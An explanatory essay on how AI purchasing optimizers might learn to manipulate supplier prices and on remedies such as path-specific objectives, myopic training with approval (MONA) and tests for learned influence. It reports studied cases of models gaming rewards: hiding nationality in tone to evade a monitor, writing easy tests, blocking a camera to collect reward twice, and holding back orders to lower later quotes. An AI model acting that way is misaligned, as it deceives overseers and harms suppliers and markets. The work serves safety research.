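Human buyers are slow, which is expensive when prices are rising. Memory-chip prices, for example, rose to about four and a half times their starting level in the year to the third quarter of 2026. If copper prices rose steadily at that rate, about 0.4% a day, an 11-day negotiation over the copper buyer's 150 units would add about 800 to the bill. A week's delay would cancel the 500 gained from the menu. When prices are as likely to fall as to rise, delay doesn't raise the expected price, although the company still has to wait for its cooling system.

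Rivals that buy automatically can make a short delay costly. Suppose a rival's software takes 50 units while the copper buyer's staff are still deciding. The starting price rises from 100 to 105, and the menu now earns 3,750, less than the 4,000 a price-taking optimizer would have gained by ordering 200 units immediately. Software also costs much less than a purchasing manager's salary. A simulated year of running the vending machine cost $104 in fees with GPT-6 Sol and $810 with GPT-6 Astra.

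The company can recover much of the lost time by making the decision in advance. The optimizer prepares the menu before any quote arrives, and the buyer works out which design to take at each price. For firm quotes that apply to any quantity, the copper menu gives these instructions:

| Quoted price per unit | Copper to buy |
|---|---|
| Below 125 | 200 units |
| 125 to 135 | 150 units |
| 135 to 145 | 100 units |
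| 145 to 155 | 50 units |
| Above 155 | None |

A few lines of ordinary code can apply this table within a second of receiving a quote, which is fast enough even for quotes that expire within the hour. The code contains no information about the suppliers, and the people who wrote the instructions can read every line of it. However, the company loses its buyer power. At a quote of 120, the program buys 200 units and gains 4,000, which is 500 less than a successful negotiation would gain. A company could use the program in turbulent weeks and its negotiators in quiet ones.

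Standing instructions don't work with a seller who insists on negotiating. If rivals' software agents can settle such deals in minutes, the company has to accept worse terms, wait for its own staff to negotiate, or let software negotiate too. A separate chatbot with fixed limits that sends the optimizer only a price would still keep knowledge of the suppliers out of the design work. If one general-purpose agent did both jobs, it could use what it had learned about a supplier when choosing a metal.

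## How repeated use and training can restore the incentive to influence prices

An optimizer that never deals with a supplier still affects the next price table through what the company orders. A firm quote fixes today's price, but the seller can charge a different price next month. If the optimizer's score or training reward covers several months, it can gain by influencing later quotes.

### Two rounds of firm quotes

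Suppose the large copper buyer orders twice from the same dealer, and each quote is firm for any quantity. The dealer first quotes 120, expects an order for 200 units, and takes a smaller order as a sign of weak demand. If the buyer orders 150 units, the matching market price would be 115, and the dealer moves its next quote halfway there, to 117.5.

| First order | First gain | Second quote | Second order | Second gain | Total gain |
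|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 4,000 | 120 | 200 | 4,000 | 8,000 |
| 150 | 3,750 | 117.5 | 212.5 | 4,516 | 8,266 |

An optimizer scored on the first round alone orders 200 units. If it is scored on both rounds, it gives up 250 in the first to gain 516 in the second. Its best first order is then about 147 units, for a total of 8,267. The dealer misread the small order, so it sells copper at 117.5 that it has to buy at 121.25. It loses about 800 on the second order, slightly more than it made on the first.

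A buyer one tenth the size would gain only about 0.25 in this way if the dealer sets one quote for all its customers, so a scale cap still helps. The cap helps much less if the dealer sets a separate quote for each customer. *Revenue Optimization in Posted-Price Auctions with Strategic Buyers* (2014) studied a seller who offers a buyer a price each round and learns from the answers. A buyer who knows the seller's pricing rule and cares enough about later rounds does best by refusing early offers. A single false refusal can push later offers below half of what the good is worth to the buyer.

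*Learning Prices for Repeated Auctions with Strategic Buyers* (2013) found, as earlier economists had, that a seller gains nothing by basing prices on a buyer's past behaviour if the buyer plans ahead, so sellers have their own reason to ignore past orders. *Repeated Sales with Heterogeneous Buyer Sophistication* (2025) covers the case where future prices no longer depend on what the buyer does. The buyer's best policy is then to take each price as given. A company could get close to this case by agreeing all later prices in advance.

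### How training rewards holding back

The incentive can appear even if each score covers only one round. Suppose the company trains several versions of an optimizer, scores each one order at a time, and once a year copies the version with the highest total profit. A version that happens to order a little less than the others gets lower quotes later, so the company keeps it. The yearly selection therefore rewards lowering the next quote, even though none of the searches considered it.

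Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift*, tested this with a program that plays the prisoner's dilemma against its own previous move. Defecting adds half a point to the present round and takes one point from the next. In the copper case, cooperating means ordering less now to get a lower quote later. They set the learning algorithm to count only the present round, so the program should have learned to defect. They call the incentive to cooperate "hidden" as long as the program does not act on it.

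Ordinary training almost always kept the incentive hidden, but population-based training did not. This method trains many learners side by side and regularly replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth. With large populations and frequent replacement, the learners often cooperated. Learners also cooperated when a second algorithm adjusted them to raise their total reward over several rounds, but not when it counted the reward from only one round. In a companion test, where a deliberately bad prediction made a later one easier, learners under population-based training again learned to sacrifice present accuracy for future accuracy.

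Q-learning, the trial-and-error method from the price-fixing experiments, revealed the incentive in 10 of 30 runs without a second algorithm. These runs needed a specially chosen starting point, and without one the program always learned to defect. The program usually repeated its last move, so most of its records of cooperating came from rounds that followed cooperation, and those rounds gave higher rewards. It therefore attributed to the current move a reward that came from the previous one. Krueger and colleagues think a similar confusion explains why population-based training produced cooperation even when it evaluated learners on a single round.

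One proposed fix, context swapping, moves each learner to a different copy of the environment after every round. A learner that cooperates then leaves the benefit to whichever learner arrives next. In the prisoner's dilemma, context swapping cut cooperation almost to the level of ordinary training, although cooperation still reached 20% in one setting with ten learners.

Context swapping hardly helped in a simulated news service whose readers become more interested in whatever it shows them. Population-based training made the service better at predicting clicks, but it also made readers' interests change faster and further, with or without swapping. Krueger and colleagues suspected that the copies of the simulation had grown so different that the best behaviour in one no longer suited another.

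A copper buyer has only one real market, so it can't rotate its optimizers between copies of the market, but it can compare versions of an optimizer inside it. If ten versions buy at a common quote, they face the same dilemma as the parts of a split company, so a version that buys less to lower the price scores worse than the others. That version would score best if the company tested each one in its own simulated market. Nobody seems to have tried comparing purchasing optimizers in a shared market, but the method relies on the same principle as context swapping.

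Later work suggests other ways the incentive could return. *Survival is the Only Reward* (2026) reports early signs of it in agents trained repeatedly on their own successful outputs. Such an agent's behaviour becomes training data for its next version, which seems to favour behaviour that brings benefits after the update. *Joint Scoring Rules* (2024) mentions economic competition as another source of selection. Even if a company never compares versions of its optimizer by profit, rivals whose optimizers influence prices may outgrow it.

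### Stable orders and optimal orders

In the terms of Perdomo and colleagues, the settled price taker's order of 200 units is performatively stable, and the price maker's order of 150 is performatively optimal. To write out the difference, let S(q, p) = V(q) − pq be the score, and p(q) the price that an order of q units produces. Then

stable order: the q* that maximizes S(q, p(q*)) over q,

optimal order: the q that maximizes S(q, p(q)).

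The search for a stable order varies the quantity at a fixed price, while the search for an optimal order also lets the price change.

A company can check stability from its own records by searching again at the price it paid and seeing whether the order changes. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner point out that optimality is harder to check, because data collected under one choice generally don't show what would have happened under another.

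Ordinary learning tends towards stability. *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (2026) proves that a learning algorithm converges to a stable choice, or a stable mixture of choices, if its regret grows more slowly than the number of rounds. Regret measures how much better the best single choice would have done on the same data. Holding the data fixed leaves out the learner's own influence on it, just as a price taker ignores its own effect on prices. A company that wants price-taking should therefore worry less about retraining itself than about anything that adds up results across rounds.

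The incentive to add them up is strongest where the stable choice is poor. *Outside the Echo Chamber* (2021) showed that a stable choice can be arbitrarily worse than the optimal one. *Strategically Deceptive Model Deployment in Performative Prediction* (2025) includes a seller whose demand falls as its price rises. If the seller treats demand as fixed, it keeps raising the price until nobody buys, and this stable price is twice the optimal one. In *Performative Market Making*, simulated traders who allowed for the feedback between strategies and prices outperformed those who did not, and their advantage grew as the feedback strengthened.

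### Keeping the unaffected price in the score

In *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022) change the objective itself. They call a part of the world "delicate" if it is hard to write a good reward for it and easy to do harm by influencing it deliberately. A market price is one of their examples, because deliberately influencing it may be illegal.

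A path-specific objective leaves out any effect on the score that passes through the delicate part. For two copper orders, it replaces the real second quote with p̄, the quote that would have followed a default first order:

V(q₁) − p₁q₁ + V(q₂) − p̄q₂.

The first order, q₁, no longer affects the second price used in the score, so the optimizer gains nothing by ordering less. If the default is 200 units, p̄ is 120 and the optimizer orders 200. In the second round, it uses the real quote, even if that differs from p̄. An agent in the paper behaves the same way when a person blocks its shortest path beside a river. It takes the long way round rather than push the person into the river, but it uses the short path if the person has fallen in by accident.

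Someone other than the optimizer must estimate the unaffected price, p̄, and the estimate must not depend on the optimizer's actual order. The designers can simulate the market under a trusted default policy, apply a rule for how prices usually move, or freeze the price at its present level. Without a firm quote, the choice of default matters a great deal. If the default is to buy nothing, the unaffected price is 100. The optimizer then orders 300 units and gains nothing. The company should use the order a price taker settles on as the default.

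Electricity researchers already estimate unaffected prices. *Parametric and Generative Forecasts of EPEX Day-Ahead Energy Market Curves* (2026) forecasts supply curves for a power exchange and distinguishes the price without a large battery from the price with it. Yi and colleagues also start from the price without the battery. These models are meant to help battery operators exploit their batteries' effect on the price, but a company could leave the market model to forecasters and give its optimizer only the unaffected price.

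In the two-round example, the company gives up 267, or about 3% of its best gain. A bad estimate can cost it more. Without a firm quote, a company whose estimate is 5 too low orders 225 units and gains 3,375, which is 625 less than with the right estimate.

Farquhar, Carey and Everitt tested the method in the news simulation from Krueger and colleagues. All three ways of estimating the unaffected interests slowed the change in readers' interests, with no meaningful loss of accuracy and less than 15% more training time. The interests still changed, as they did even with random recommendations. Similarly, an optimizer with no incentive to influence the copper price will still raise it from 100 to 120. Farquhar, Carey and Everitt also warn that experiments alone can't identify these effects over several rounds, so designers need a simulator or further assumptions.

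In an older proposal, an AI system prepares for a possible shutdown instruction without trying to influence whether it comes. *Human Control* (2023) treats that proposal as a special case of this method. A copper optimizer could similarly prepare for a price rise without trying to prevent it. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (2024) is more critical of the underlying definition of an incentive, which counts some influence produced by optimization as only an accidental side effect. It adopts a broader definition that includes such influence.

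### Scoring one round at a time

A simpler remedy is to score each order separately. This requires only the firm quote for the current round, so nobody has to estimate an unaffected price. The company again gives up 267 in the two-round example, and it also loses legitimate planning across rounds. For example, a mould for cooling plates that costs 200 and saves 150 in each of two rounds gains 100 overall, but an optimizer scored only on the first round would reject it because it loses 50 in that round.

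Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, describe a way to keep such planning. MONA stands for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval". Training rewards each action with

immediate reward + an overseer's approval,

and with nothing that happens later. The overseer judges how useful the action looks for the future without seeing its results. An engineer could credit the mould with 150 of future savings and give no credit for a smaller order that might lower the next quote. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues prove that this removes the incentive to control later states and rewards. The agent still has an incentive to impress the overseer, as an optimizer may with a human buyer.

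In one of their experiments, a language model reviewed invented loan applications. It first rewrote each application without the applicant's nationality and then decided from the rewritten text alone, while a monitor penalized any mention of nationality. In the data, nationality predicted the right decision every time and cash flow only 70% of the time. Ordinary reinforcement learning rewarded the rewriting when the later decision was right, and the model learned to convey nationality through its tone, describing the same finances more doubtfully for an English applicant than for a Welsh one. With MONA, nationality had no effect on the decisions.

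In another experiment, the model wrote tests for a program and then the program itself. With ordinary training, it wrote tests that were correct but too easy, whereas with MONA it wrote programs that did better on separate, high-quality tests. A third experiment used a simple grid where an agent could block a camera and then collect its reward twice. In *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, Heath (2026) confirmed from the released data that the agent cheated in 91.5% of cases with ordinary training and in none with MONA. Holding back on a copper order is similar to these tricks because a first step that earns little sets up a larger reward later.

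The protection depends on how the overseer decides what to approve. When Farquhar, Varma and colleagues based approval on what happened after a frozen model finished the loan task, the hidden use of nationality returned. A manager who judges this year's design by next year's actual copper bill would make the same mistake, because the bill reflects any drop in the quote that the design caused.

MONA can also reduce performance, since an agent can't learn a good strategy if the overseer doesn't see its merits. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues did not recommend it for the systems of early 2025. Heath replaced the perfect overseer in the grid experiment with one trained on examples. The best version never cheated, but it did the intended task only 11.9% of the time, compared with 99.9% under the perfect overseer. Heath's training runs were very short, so longer ones might do better.

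Scoring each round separately does not remove the incentive to influence prices if the company then selects versions by their yearly profit. Population-based training brought the incentive back in this way. The company also has to score each round separately when it chooses between versions.

### Training on recorded prices only

An optimizer trained on old price records can't change those prices, so its training can't reward it for doing so. The price-taking version of Yi and colleagues' battery uses historical prices in this way.

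*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) makes a stricter form of this rule central to a proposed system that predicts without pursuing goals. The system's training may depend only on a fixed dataset and prior assumptions. The results of using the system must not affect its training or the choice of later versions. The paper proves that, under further assumptions, such training is unlikely to produce a dangerous predictor. The proof doesn't cover a design optimizer, because it pursues an objective, but a company can still adopt the rule.

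Whoever prepares the records has to remove the company's own influence from them. If lower quotes regularly followed small orders, an optimizer with access to both could learn the connection. Records of what other buyers paid are safer, although a large buyer affects those prices too. The company gives up its buyer power, and the optimizer may choose badly when prices fall outside the recorded range.

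*Joint Scoring Rules* points out that a system trained entirely on historical data might still try to influence outcomes once it is in use and knows that it can. A general-purpose language model that has read about buyers holding back would be an obvious candidate.

### Testing for learned price influence

A tester can look for price influence by changing a fact that should make no difference, as Farquhar, Varma and colleagues did when they swapped the nationality on loan applications. The tester quotes the optimizer a price of 120 and says this is its last order, then repeats the quote and says the same dealer will set another price afterwards. A price taker orders 200 units both times. An optimizer that orders 150 when it expects another round has learned to reduce its order to influence the next price.

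For a program that can't read such instructions, the tester can train two copies in simulated markets, one where the next quote depends on earlier orders and one where it doesn't. The two copies should order the same amount at the same price. This also tests the training method if the tester includes every step that selects between versions.

If a program does not learn to influence prices during training, it may only be a weak learner. *PowerMarketJax* (2026) trained four kinds of program to make offers in a simulated power market. The generators could have gained £9.05 million a day if they had all raised their offers for reserve power to £150 per megawatt-hour, but none of the programs learned to do this. One earned £3.95 million a day less after training than before. A more capable learner might have found the opportunity.

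The company may also want to know whether its real suppliers respond to its orders at all. Gower-Winter and Krempl (2026), in *Actions Have Consequences*, propose a randomized test for predictions that can change outcomes. A copper buyer could adapt it by choosing at random between a normal order and a small one, and recording whether the next quote falls. If this happens after a share a of normal orders and a share b of small ones, their formula gives the approximate number of orders needed in each group:

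N = 3.84 × [2(a + b) − (a + b)²] / [2(a − b)²].

For shares of 50% and 90%, about 10 orders of each kind are enough. For shares of 50% and 60%, the company needs about 190 of each, which would take 32 years of monthly orders, and it would still miss the effect about half the time.

Outsiders have even less information, especially if the buyer can store what it buys. *Strategic Arbitrage in Electricity Markets* (2026) explains that grid operators have no clear way to recognise a battery that holds back power to move prices. They can check a power station's offers against the price of its fuel, but the value of stored energy depends on what the battery might earn later. An optimizer that stockpiles copper could likewise justify a small order by what the copper might be worth later. If the company lets it buy only what the current design will use, an engineer can work out what another unit of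 copper would have added to the design and compare that with the price.
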